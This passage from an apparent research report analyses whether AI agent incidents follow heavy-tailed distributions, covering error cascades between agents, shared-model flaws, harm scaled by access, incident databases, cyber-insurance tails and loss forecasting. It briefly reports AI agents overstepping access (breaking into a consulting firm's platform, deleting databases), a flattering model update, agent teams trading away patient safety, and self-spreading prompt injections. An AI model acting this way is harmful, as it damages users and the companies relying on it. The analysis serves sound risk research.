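Incidents from AI agents could have a heavy tail for at least three reasons. An error may spread from one agent to the next, as failures do in a power grid. A single flaw may affect every company that uses the same model. Or the harm may scale with the size of whatever an agent can access, such as a company's customer database. Researchers have tested parts of each explanation, mostly in experiments, but almost none of them measured harm.

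### Errors that spread from agent to agent

Errors that spread between agents can produce a power law only if each error causes close to one further error on average, at least some of the time, and the chain can pass through many agents before anyone stops it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways errors could spread. One agent's mistake can become another agent's input, or agents can reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently (conformity bias).

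*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested conformity in 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents picked from the titles alone. Others, in separate groups of 720, also saw how many recommendations each song had already received in their group. Half of these groups saw the songs in random order, and half saw them ranked by popularity.

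Agents that saw the counts tended to follow them. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each group's recommendations departed from those of agents that saw no counts, and compared this with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment with people. The AI groups' departure was about nine times as large as the human groups' when songs were in random order, and four times as large when songs were ranked. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back towards the songs that people preferred independently, but the AI groups showed no consistent correction.

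More capable models herded less. With ranked songs, GPT-5 came close to the human result, while the small model Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times as far from it. The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to different songs and chose which to download. Each AI group ran on a single model, so the results may not hold for groups that mix models.

The experiment shows that agents copy each other, but it measures popularity, not harm. It also provides no cascade sizes to fit a tail to. Each agent could recommend at most four songs regardless of what the others did, so copying changed which songs became most popular without triggering extra activity.

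In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) measured cascade sizes in teams of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. They counted the steps, such as delegating a subtask or contradicting another agent, that followed from each initial claim. A truncated power law fitted these counts better than a lognormal or a pure power law. The density exponent was 2.22, so α was 1.22, and the largest cascade had 1,320 steps.

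The largest cascades grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, which makes them about 34 times as large in a team of 512 as in a team of 8. Venkatesh and Cui gave larger teams more work, which may account for some of this growth. They explain the tail with a branching ratio near 1, limits on each agent's memory and budget, and a tendency for agents to build on claims that are already active. Branching alone would not explain the tail, because the simplest branching model gives α = 0.5 at the critical point.

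Most of these steps were ordinary work, so a large cascade was not necessarily a bad one. But 68% of the runs with the most intense coordination failed at their task. Although stronger models were less prone to herding in the song experiment, they had heavier tails here, so we can't assume that better models will make cascades smaller.

Errors can also build up inside a single agent. *World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027) measured the mismatch between the actual state of a task and the state an agent's actions implied. It treated each unbroken run of steps with a large mismatch as one event, and the sum of those mismatches as the event's size. In a puzzle, the largest event grew from 7 to 490 as the task got longer. Part of that growth is automatic, because a longer task allows longer runs of errors.

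Song and Cai's tests on simulated retail tasks favoured a lognormal or a truncated power law over a pure power law, although their abstract reports "power-law behavior". A simple model in which an agent that is wrong tends to stay wrong also explained part of the pattern. Song and Cai conclude that the evidence does not support a "universal or sharply defined critical regime". Even a very long run of errors by one agent may harm only one customer, unless other agents or systems act on the result.

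### Estimating the branching ratio from a log

A company could test for spread directly by recording which errors caused which. Suppose its log contains 100 errors that arose on their own, 30 that those errors caused, and 9 that the 30 caused. The 130 errors in the first two generations caused 39 errors, so the estimated branching ratio λ is 39/130 = 0.30. The last 9 are left out of the denominator because the log ends before any errors they caused would appear. If the company followed them up and found no further errors, the estimate would be 39/139 = 0.28.

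At a branching ratio of λ = 0.30, the average cascade has 1.4 errors, and fewer than one in 100 million would reach 30 errors. If every deployment had this ratio, the spread of errors could not produce a heavy tail.

But an average λ of 0.30 can hide a few dangerous deployments. Suppose 95 of the 100 original errors arise where λ is 0.25, and 5 arise in tightly connected systems where λ is 1. The log would then be expected to contain the 100 original errors, about 29 that they triggered directly, and about 11 triggered by those 29, which gives a nearly identical estimate of 0.31. But each of the five errors in connected systems has about a 1 in 40 chance of starting a cascade of 1,000 or more errors, so about 1 in 800 of all original errors would start one. Companies should therefore estimate λ separately for different kinds of deployment, and for busy and quiet periods.

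The estimate of λ also depends on correctly identifying what caused each failure. If two agents fail a minute apart because they run on the same flawed model, a rule based on timing would wrongly count the first failure as the cause of the second, and the estimate would be too high. Records of the messages and files that agents exchange would help distinguish shared causes from failures that spread from one agent to another.

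### Weaker checking in teams

The branching ratio, λ, depends on how many agents use each output and how often they pass on an error. If three agents use each output and each passes on 10% of errors, λ is 0.3. If each passes on a third of errors, λ reaches 1.

Using more agents doesn't necessarily lead to more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

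Teams generally gave up more safety than single agents did, but the gap varied by model and task. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. When Mythos Preview built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, teams scored 3 points worse than single agents.

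Teams tested the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, the average advantage of single agents fell from 24 points to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours. The behaviours explained less of the gap on the news recommender. Peer review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification.

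The study did not follow errors from agent to agent, so it gives no estimate of λ. It does cast doubt on calculations that treat each agent as an independent check. If eight agents each caught half of all errors independently, only 1 error in 256 would get past all of them. But in these teams, agents often left a problem alone because it lay outside their assigned task.

### One flaw that reaches many users

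A shared flaw can cause a huge incident even if the agents never communicate. For this to happen, many agents must depend on the same component, it must fail for them in a similar way, and the failure must last long enough to do harm. When the shared component is the model, Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse.

The best-measured condition is dependence on a few companies. Trout and colleagues took their figure of over 80% of deployments on three providers from Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Other figures also put the combined share near or above 80%, but they disagree about which provider is largest. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures put Anthropic first by share of companies' AI use in live products. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gave OpenAI about 56% of spending. EMARKETER's *OpenAI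 leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports what the 100 technology chiefs in a16z's survey expected for 2026:

| Provider | Share of use, mid-2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Expected market share, 2026 (EMARKETER) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 53% |
| Google | 20% | 18% |
| Total | 77% | 89% |

If a flaw affects one provider at a time, the largest provider's share matters more than the combined share, and in these surveys it could be a third of the market or more than half. The surveys also cover business AI in general, not agents specifically. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents rely on the same three providers.

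There is less evidence that failures hit all of a provider's users at once. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and reversed the change about a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Trout and colleagues also describe a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customer data, but they say security researchers found most such vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale.

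Provider-wide failures may produce a separate cluster of very large incidents instead of a power law. Suppose 100,000 companies use agents and each relies on one provider. One incident in 10,000 comes from a flaw in a provider's model and affects all of that provider's customers, while the rest affect a single company each. Using the market shares Menlo Ventures reports for the three big providers, a provider-wide incident would affect 20,000, 25,000 or 32,000 companies. The exceedance curve would drop to 1 in 10,000 just above one company, stay flat until 20,000, and reach zero after 32,000. A power law would also include incidents that affect 10, 100 or 1,000 companies.

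An analyst with 500 records from this example would have a 95% chance of seeing no provider-wide incidents. In that case, every record would show one affected company, and no statistical test of the records could reveal the hump. The analyst would have to find it by checking which components the companies share.

Failures in smaller shared components could cause incidents with sizes between the humps. A plug-in might have 50 business customers and a popular application 3,000. If the number of customers per component follows a power law, and every component is equally likely to fail, the number of companies affected follows the same power law. A flaw in a large provider's model can also affect only some of its customers, for example if it appears only when agents use a particular tool.

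Backups reduce the risk from some failures. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a second provider ready, and that each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. But a backup takes over only if someone notices that the main model has failed, which is easy in an outage and much harder when an agent produces plausible but wrong results.

### Harm that scales with what an agent can reach

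The same mistake can harm ten people at a small company and millions at a large one. Trout and colleagues describe how an autonomous agent broke into an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey and within two hours could read and change the platform's database. The platform had over 40,000 users, so the same flaw at a company with 40 users would have exposed about a thousandth as many people.

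This resembles the argument that large blackouts come from large cities. It requires three things: the things agents can reach must have heavy-tailed sizes, losses must grow with those sizes, and better protection must not make incidents much rarer at large organisations. The first is very likely, because most companies are small and a few are enormous, and the same is true of user bases, databases and account balances.

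If losses are proportional to reach, both have the same α. Suppose the number of users an agent can affect has α = 1.2, and each incident harms a random share of them. If that share doesn't depend on the number of users, the number of people harmed also has α = 1.2.

The distribution of company sizes is not enough to predict the tail, because two other effects could change α. Large companies may run more agents and so have more incidents. If the number of incidents grows in proportion to company size, α falls from 1.2 to 0.2. Large companies may also restrict each agent to one department or a few accounts. If harm grows only as the square root of company size, α instead rises from 1.2 to 2.4, which is high enough for a finite variance.

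Analysts could test this explanation by dividing each loss by the size of what the agent could reach. If the tail largely disappears, differences in reach explain most of it. Incident records would need to include both figures.

Inherited size needs the fewest assumptions, because it can produce a heavy tail without any critical point or contact between agents. It also suggests that a company can cap its losses by giving an agent access to one account instead of a thousand, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

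### Whether companies run agents near a limit

Companies might adjust their agents' autonomy much as a self-organising grid adjusts its spare capacity. In months with few incidents, they could require fewer approvals, raise spending limits and widen access, because each change saves staff time. After an incident, they would tighten the rules. If large cascades become possible above a certain level of autonomy, this feedback could keep autonomy close to that level.

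Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed adoption because they were worried about errors. This is evidence that companies are cautious, but not that they relax when nothing goes wrong.

A proper test would need monthly records from many companies showing what share of actions a person approves, how much agents can spend, how long they run unattended, and when incidents and near misses occur. If the hypothesis is right, autonomy will rise in quiet periods and fall after incidents, and λ will rise with autonomy but stay near 1 in the long run.

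Rising and falling autonomy would not be enough on its own. A thermostat also switches back and forth around a set level, but it has no critical point. Companies that react strongly to small incidents might settle at λ = 0.3 and never have a large cascade.

Song and Cai offer some evidence on whether agents have a sharp limit. When they increased the stress on agents in a puzzle, the rate of collapse rose steeply. The amount of added stress predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen run that collapsed had about a 98% chance of having more added stress than one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

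In ordinary retail tasks, early signs of stress predicted later failure with an AUROC of only 0.616, and task difficulty predicted it about as well. So although an agent can break down abruptly under artificial pressure, there is little sign that ordinary work keeps it close to that point.

Perrier's mathematical argument helps to show that a sharp limit produces a power law only under particular conditions. In this model, a control parameter, such as an AI system's computing resources or the strength of an attack on it, varies at random. The loss is zero below a threshold. In one version, it is enormous just above the threshold and smaller further away.

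Suppose the loss doubles each time the distance above the threshold halves. If the parameter is equally likely to land anywhere near the threshold, halving the distance also halves the chance of landing that close. Doubling the size of a loss therefore halves the chance of a loss at least that large, which is a power law with α = 1. More generally, if the loss is proportional to the distance to the power −k, then α = 1/k.

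This works only if the loss grows without limit as the parameter approaches the threshold, and the parameter has a real chance of landing close to it. Perrier's main worked example, a type of sudden change called a fold, does not meet the first condition. In a fold, the system's new state is proportional to the square root of the parameter's distance from the threshold, so losses are small near the threshold and grow with distance. Losses then follow a power law only if the control parameter does too. Perrier calls this a toy model and does not fit it to data.

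### Where agents differ from grids

When a power line fails, the power it carried immediately shifts to other lines, whereas a stopped agent's work can usually wait. The closest equivalent for agents is an outage at a model provider that sends its customers' requests to other providers. If Anthropic's 32% share in Menlo Ventures' survey moved to OpenAI and Google in proportion to their existing shares, the load on each would rise by 71%. That might cause a second outage, but providers can limit requests or switch customers to smaller models.

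People also have more time to stop an agent than to stop a grid collapse. The Spanish grid failed within half a minute of its first large disconnection, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted for days. A company can revoke an agent's access or restore a deleted database from a backup, though it cannot recall leaked data.

Incident sizes can follow a power law even when people can stop the incidents. Suppose the damage doubles every hour, and each hour there is a 50% chance that someone stops it. The chance that an incident reaches a given size then halves each time that size doubles, which is a power law with α = 1. If the chance of stopping it each hour rises to 75%, α becomes 2. Faster detection makes the tail lighter, but it remains a power law until something else limits the damage.

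AI agents also change much faster than grids. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. A self-organising system needs time to settle, and a new model could change λ before that happens. Replacing models quickly can also help, because developers may remove a flaw before it causes a major loss.

Another difference is that attackers, unlike storms, can deliberately target the most widely used component. They can also write a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in text that an agent reads) that makes each affected agent pass it to several others, pushing λ above 1. Researchers have demonstrated such self-spreading attacks, but Trout and colleagues report that none has yet caused a major loss. Analysts should fit separate distributions to accidents and attacks, because accident data may be of very little use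 for estimating how far a deliberate attack could spread.

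## Testing the severity data that exist for AI and cyber incidents

Nobody appears to have published a tail fit for dollar losses or deaths from AI incidents, with or without agents. The closest available fit is for press coverage. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searched hundreds of millions of news records for AI incidents and grouped reports of the same event. The number of reports per incident followed a power law with an exponent of about 2.53. If that is the density exponent, α is about 1.5.

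Press coverage is a poor measure of harm because an embarrassing mistake by a famous company's chatbot can attract more reporters than a larger loss at an unknown firm. The number of reports per incident also covers a narrow range. In the two public databases that Zhang and colleagues used to develop their grouping method, even large incidents rarely had more than 40 to 50 reports.

### Catalogues of agent incidents

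The registry by Kumar and colleagues comes closest to a list of agent incidents. Of its 487 records, 184 involve realised harm. A generative AI agent acted in 81 of those, the figure used in earlier sections. The other 103 include failures of autonomous machines without generative AI, attacks on AI systems, and cases where a person acted on an AI's output.

If all 184 records stated a dollar loss above a common threshold, they would be enough to estimate α with a standard error of about 7%. But too few state a loss, and those that describe a size use different units. One involves code that ran on 16 people's machines without their consent, another 11,908 working credentials, and a third more than 30,000 downloads.

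The registry cannot give failure rates either, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Its contents also depend heavily on who publishes. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. The share of records with realised harm is 8% for AI assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents, but this gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because the two groups contain different mixes of records. Research demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which hardly ever involve harm, make up 76 of the 83 records for assistants and 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents.

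Another possible source is OpenAI's own disclosures, which covered 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That is too few to determine the shape of the tail, even if every case came with a dollar loss. With 19 losses above the threshold and an estimated α of 1, the 95% range would run from 0.60 to 1.50. Misbehaviour doesn't always cause harm, and one company's disclosures are not a random sample of incidents.

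Insurance claims would normally be better data, but Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) write in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist. To check the scale of their assumed losses, they collected 31 public events, ranging from $812, after an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer, to a projected $2.3 billion from a cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. Most of the large events are ordinary cyberattacks or software failures. A tail fitted to these 31 events would mainly reflect which events Xu and colleagues selected. Their simulations also contain very large losses, but they use the formula for the average of a lognormal, so they assumed the shape of the tail.

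### Severity grades from a language model

The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public and from experts. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade the harm in each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* distinguishes ten types of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss.

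Many of these incidents have little to do with agents. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, and about half of the incidents were intentional.

As explained earlier, grades alone cannot show a power law, and these grades are also unreliable. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimates from spot checks that about 20% of incidents may have a grade one or two points away from the one a person would give. In a pilot study described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately graded ten incidents for all ten types of harm. Their agreement score was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models matched or exceeded this low level of agreement when compared with the experts' final joint grades.

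Grading errors can make the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose that, of 1,000 incidents, 900 belong in grade 1, 90 in grade 2, 9 in grade 3 and 1 in grade 4. If the model grades 2% of the mildest incidents two points too high, it puts 18 of them in grade 3, twice as many as belong there. Grading severe incidents too low cannot offset this, because there are so few of them.

Two papers show the limits of the tracker's data. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a June 2026 version with 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 grades, one each for direct, indirect and inferred harm of each of the ten types. The paper treats the grades only as rankings, which is sensible but rules out estimating α. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses grades of national-security impact as a proxy for the severity of 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles.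 Of these incidents, 96% were graded negligible or minor, which leaves only three to describe the tail.

The tracker's counts of people affected are more promising. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Number of People Affected* shows how many medium- and high-severity incidents involved more than 1,000 people and how many involved more than 1 million. If sizes follow a power law, these two counts are enough to estimate α. For example, if 1 in 30 of the incidents above 1,000 people also exceeds 1 million, α is about 0.5. But two counts are not enough to test whether sizes follow a power law. An analyst would also have to use only the counts of people harmed, not the tracker's separate counts of people merely exposed to a risk.

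### How severe are language models' wrong answers?

Researchers can also measure the severity of errors directly by testing models. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Other language models scored the answers in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident invention). Wang then fitted five distributions to the scores of each model's wrong answers.

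A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for 4, an exponential for 4 and a pure power law for none. Wang calls the 17 models in the first two groups heavy-tailed, meaning that their scores fall off more slowly than an exponential. But a better fit for a stretched exponential doesn't establish this by itself, because that distribution can also fall faster than an exponential, depending on its shape parameter. The maximum score is also only 4, so nobody can tell how the tail would continue.

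These are also distributions of scores, not of harm. Wang summarises each model's tail with a formula from earthquake science, in which the number of errors scoring at least m falls by a factor of 10^b with each extra point. As with the severity grades discussed earlier, α depends on how much more harm each extra point represents, which nobody has measured. Wang's estimates of b range from 0.60 to 1.25, and α would equal b if each point meant ten times as much harm, or b/2 if each point meant a hundred times as much.

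The study's most useful result for forecasting is that a model's errors on easy questions did not reliably predict its errors on hard ones. Wang estimated b from each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many errors scoring 3 or more the model would make on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but the rank correlation was 0.44, well short of the 0.75 Wang had set in advance as a pass. The predicted numbers were much too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for the other 4.

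The slope b was similar for easy and hard questions, averaging 0.92 and 0.96, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity. A company that tests its agents on routine tasks and then gives them harder ones could therefore underestimate how many severe errors they will make, even if the shape of the tail stays the same.

Severe errors also differed in kind from mild ones. Three people classified a sample of 519 answers. Among the mildest errors, 71% were failures to retrieve a fact and none were fabrications, whereas 39% of the most severe errors were fabrications. If large AI incidents likewise have different causes from small ones, a curve fitted to the small ones may not fit the large ones.

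The scores are noisy. The average of two AI judges' scores had a reliability of 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and an audit found that a third of the answers given a 2 deserved a lower score. The average of the three human raters' scores was more reliable, at 0.85.

The choice of threshold matters even more. The fits for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-2-27B, the two models with the heaviest tails in the AI-scored results, include every error scored 0.5 or higher, while the fits for the other 19 models include only errors scored 2 or higher. The low b of those two models may therefore reflect their many mild errors rather than their few severe ones.

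The same problem affects the relationship between tail heaviness and model size. When thresholds were chosen automatically for each model, larger models had heavier tails (a correlation of −0.56 between size and b). When every model had the same threshold, either 0.5 or 1.5, the correlation was about +0.8, so larger models had lighter tails. Wang argues that both trends are real, because one concerns the most severe errors and the other errors in general. But most of the automatic fits cover only three to five score levels, so they provide little evidence for any trend in the tail.

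Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only answers, and a wrong answer does no harm unless someone relies on it. The damage from an agent's wrong action depends on what the agent can access, which the questions did not vary.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

Trout and colleagues compared growth in AI incidents with growth in AI use between 2023 and 2025. Their incident index combines reports in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on areas such as content moderation and banned accounts. Their usage index combines the numbers of users and messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending. Incidents rose about 3.8-fold and usage about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The estimated fall stays between 69% and 89% when any one data series is left out.

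This is fairly good evidence that use grew faster than reported problems. It is little evidence about agents, because most of the usage data come from consumer products, and the incident index counts thwarted misuse as well as real harm. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it also provides no information about the distribution of losses.

They rely on examples for that. They cite the invented refund policy and the solar company's lawsuit mentioned earlier, along with a growing number of wrongful-death suits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. The largest losses may well be growing, but that would not show that the tail is heavy.

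The largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents under any distribution, but it grows faster when the tail is heavier. Suppose the number of incidents rises from 100 to 377, in line with the index. The median size of the largest loss then grows by a factor of about 1.27 if losses are exponential, 2.4 if they are lognormal and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, and 3.8 if they follow a power law with α = 1. The speed of growth is therefore evidence about how heavy the tail is, but a few prominent examples are not enough to measure it, because they provide neither the largest loss nor the number of incidents in each period.

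Losses can also grow because companies trust AI with more. If every incident became ten times as costly, the largest would too, but the exceedance curve would only shift to the right, with the same α. Part of the increase may also come from a change in the mix of cases, since lawsuits over deaths involve a different kind of harm from disputes over refunds.

*Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) examined a public list of data breaches after reports that breaches were becoming larger and more frequent. It found no increase in size or frequency over the previous decade. Breach sizes varied so much that a run of record breaches could happen without any underlying trend.

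### Data breaches and cyber insurance claims

Cyber incidents are the closest comparison with a substantial record of real harm. Like agent incidents, they can spread through software that many companies share, and their size depends on what an intruder can reach. Several groups have fitted tails to them:

| Study | Measure of size | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette, 2010 | Identities lost per breach | Power law, α = 0.7 ± 0.1 |
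| Wheatley and colleagues, 2016 | Records per large breach, 2000–2015 | Truncated power law, α falling from 0.57 to 0.37 |
| Edwards and colleagues, 2016 | Records per breach | Lognormal |
| Henderson and colleagues, 2026 | Organisations affected per event, 2020–2024 | Power law plausible, α about 0.70 to 0.85 |

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, by Maillart and Sornette, gives an estimate that implies an infinite mean if the power law has no upper limit. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, by Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, later added a limit of about 200 million records per breach and found that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. With the 2015 figures, a breach of more than 50,000 records has about a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million, compared with 2.5% under a power law with α = 0.7 and no upper limit.

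The two studies from 2016 cover much the same years but disagree about the shape of the tail and about whether breaches were getting worse. This may be partly because Wheatley and colleagues fitted only large breaches. A lognormal fitted to breaches of all sizes gets its shape mostly from the many small ones, so it can fit well overall and still misjudge the largest. Fitting only large breaches avoids this problem but uses less data and depends on the estimated upper limit. The two shapes are also hard to tell apart, because a truncated power law bends downwards near its limit much as a lognormal does. Both have heavy tails over the range that matters, and Edwards and colleagues still put the chance of a US breach of at least 10 million records in the following year at 31%.

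Wheatley and colleagues also provide evidence that the tail of breach sizes comes from the tail of organisation sizes. They found that both the frequency and the size of breaches grow roughly as organisation size to the power 0.6. If organisation sizes have α = 1, the sizes of the organisations in a list of breaches have α = 0.4, because larger organisations have more breaches. Breach size grows more slowly than organisation size, which raises α for breach sizes to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

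That is close to Maillart and Sornette's 0.7 but well above the 0.37 that Wheatley and colleagues estimated for 2015. Maillart and Sornette also found the same distribution at organisations of different sizes, which this explanation would not predict. Inherited size is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for breaches, but probably not all of it.

None of these three studies fitted a tail to financial losses. If large breaches cost less per record than small ones, α would be higher for cost than for the number of records.

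Henderson and colleagues studied events that hit several organisations at once, which makes their work the most relevant to a flaw in a widely used AI model. An existing list of cyber catastrophes had 24 events over 30 years, but only 6 in the last decade, too few to test a power law, so they looked for smaller events of the same type in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to group claims whose descriptions indicated a common cause. This produced more than 150 events that each affected at least two organisations, with over 5,000 claims in total.

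The researchers measured an event's size by the number of organisations that filed a claim, adjusted for how many claims the data contained each year. All four known catastrophes from those years were among the ten largest events, so this measure seems to be a reasonable guide to cost. The grouping was also fairly accurate, with four mistakes in a check of 300 grouped claims. Two of the mistakes added unrelated claims to the Change Healthcare attack, one of the four catastrophes. Such mistakes make the largest events look larger, because a model is more likely to assign claims to a famous event, but at this rate the effect on α would be small.

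A power law passed the simulation test, though the data could not rule out a lognormal. The exponent α ranged from 0.70 to 0.85, meaning that each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times rarer. Henderson and colleagues extrapolated to an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data and expect one about every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

The largest event in five years of data is roughly a once-in-five-years event. Based on the fitted slope, an event 100 times as large would be 25 to 49 times rarer, or once every 125 to 245 years. This assumes that the power law continues far beyond the data and that the number of organisations an event can reach has no relevant limit.

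The dollar figure is less reliable. Assuming that losses grow in proportion to the number of victims, the extrapolation implies that the largest event from 2020 to 2024 cost between $1 billion and $2.5 billion. But one of the four catastrophes in the data is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update disrupted companies around the world. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it caused tens of billions of dollars in losses in the United States alone. The extrapolated loss could therefore be too low by a factor of ten or more.

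These cyber records are more useful for attacks that involve AI agents than for agents' own mistakes. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, 34 of the 81 harmful events in which a generative agent acted had no attacker. Data breaches include some accidents, such as lost laptops, but these have little in common with an agent deleting a database while trying to complete a task. No comparable set of loss data exists for agents' own mistakes. An α below 1 is a reasonable starting assumption for attacks that expose records or hit many organisations at once.

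## Forecasting the largest incident

To turn a fitted tail into a forecast, an analyst multiplies the yearly rate of incidents above the threshold by the chance that one of them exceeds the size of interest:

expected number above x per year = rate × (x / x_min)^(−α)

Suppose 40 incidents a year cost more than $1 million (an invented figure) and their costs follow a power law. The forecast then depends enormously on α:

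| α | Expected number above $1 billion per year | Chance of at least one in ten years | Median largest loss of the year | Largest loss in the worst 1 year in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 80% | $160 million | over $4.1 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.0013 | 1.3% | $15 million | over $85 million |
| 2.5 | about 1 in a million | 1 in 79,000 | $5 million | over $14 million |

The last three columns assume that incidents happen independently. The chance that no incident exceeds x is then e^(−N), where N is the expected number of incidents above x. Setting this chance to one half gives the median largest loss, x_min × (rate / ln 2)^(1/α).

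Uncertainty about α usually matters more than uncertainty about the rate. Suppose the insurer has recorded 100 such incidents in two and a half years and estimates α at 1.0. The expected number of incidents above $1 billion varies by a factor of 1.5 across the 95% range for the rate (about 32 to 48 a year), but by a factor of 16 across the range for α (0.8 to 1.2). Errors in α matter more for losses further above the threshold. An error of 0.1 changes the forecast by about a quarter at $10 million and by a factor of two at $1 billion.

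The forecast also depends on the shape of the tail. The lognormal in this table has a standard deviation of 2 on the natural logarithm scale, and it matches the power law with α = 1.0 at both $1 million and $10 million:

| Tail shape | Expected number above $100 million per year | Expected number above $1 billion per year | Chance of a $1 billion loss in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 80% |
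| Power law, α = 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 33% |
| Power law, α = 1.0, ceiling of $2 billion | 0.38 | 0.02 | 18% |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Lognormal | 0.12 | 0.0011 | 1% |

An insurer that reported only the estimate from the best-fitting power law would give 33%, although the records are consistent with anything from 1% to 80%. The 100 incidents can hardly narrow this range, because the expected number above $100 million is only 1 under the power law with α = 1.0 and 0.3 under the lognormal.

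*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends giving a tail figure only when the loss distribution is defensible, and otherwise describing severe but plausible scenarios without probabilities. That advice is sensible when the range is this wide, but the range is still worth publishing because it shows that a $1 billion loss cannot be dismissed.

### A model from terrorism research

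In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used several tail shapes to estimate the probability that at least one terrorist attack between 1968 and 2007 would be as deadly as the attack on New York on 11 September 2001. Their database of 13,274 deadly attacks lists 2,749 deaths for that attack.

They removed that attack from the data so that it could not influence the fit. They then resampled the remaining attacks at random 10,000 times, refitted the tail each time, and calculated the chance of at least one attack of that size. The average of these chances was their estimate. They did this for three shapes, and for the power law they also tried re-estimating the threshold in each sample:

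| Tail shape | Chance of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, threshold re-estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |

The simple formula gives a similar answer. With the threshold fixed at 10 deaths, each attack has a 2.7 in 100,000 chance of being this deadly under the power law. Over 13,274 attacks, the expected number this deadly is 0.36, so the chance of at least one is 30%.

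Clauset and Woodard reported the range of 11% to 35% instead of averaging the models, because an average can hide the uncertainty about the tail's shape. Their range is much narrower than the insurer's because they had about 1,100 attacks above the threshold and the New York attack was less than six times as deadly as the next largest. The range still leaves out some of the uncertainty, since the estimate rose to 56% when they fitted a separate tail for each type of weapon.

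They also forecast the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021, which depended more on the assumed number of attacks per year than on the shape of the tail. Deadly attacks had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody knew whether the number would fall again. The three tail shapes gave chances of 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000.

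The paper prompted a published debate. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that some discussants questioned whether attacks are independent and all come from the same distribution. Forecasts of AI incidents depend on the same assumptions, but there are far fewer records to check them against.

### Forecasting from tests before deployment

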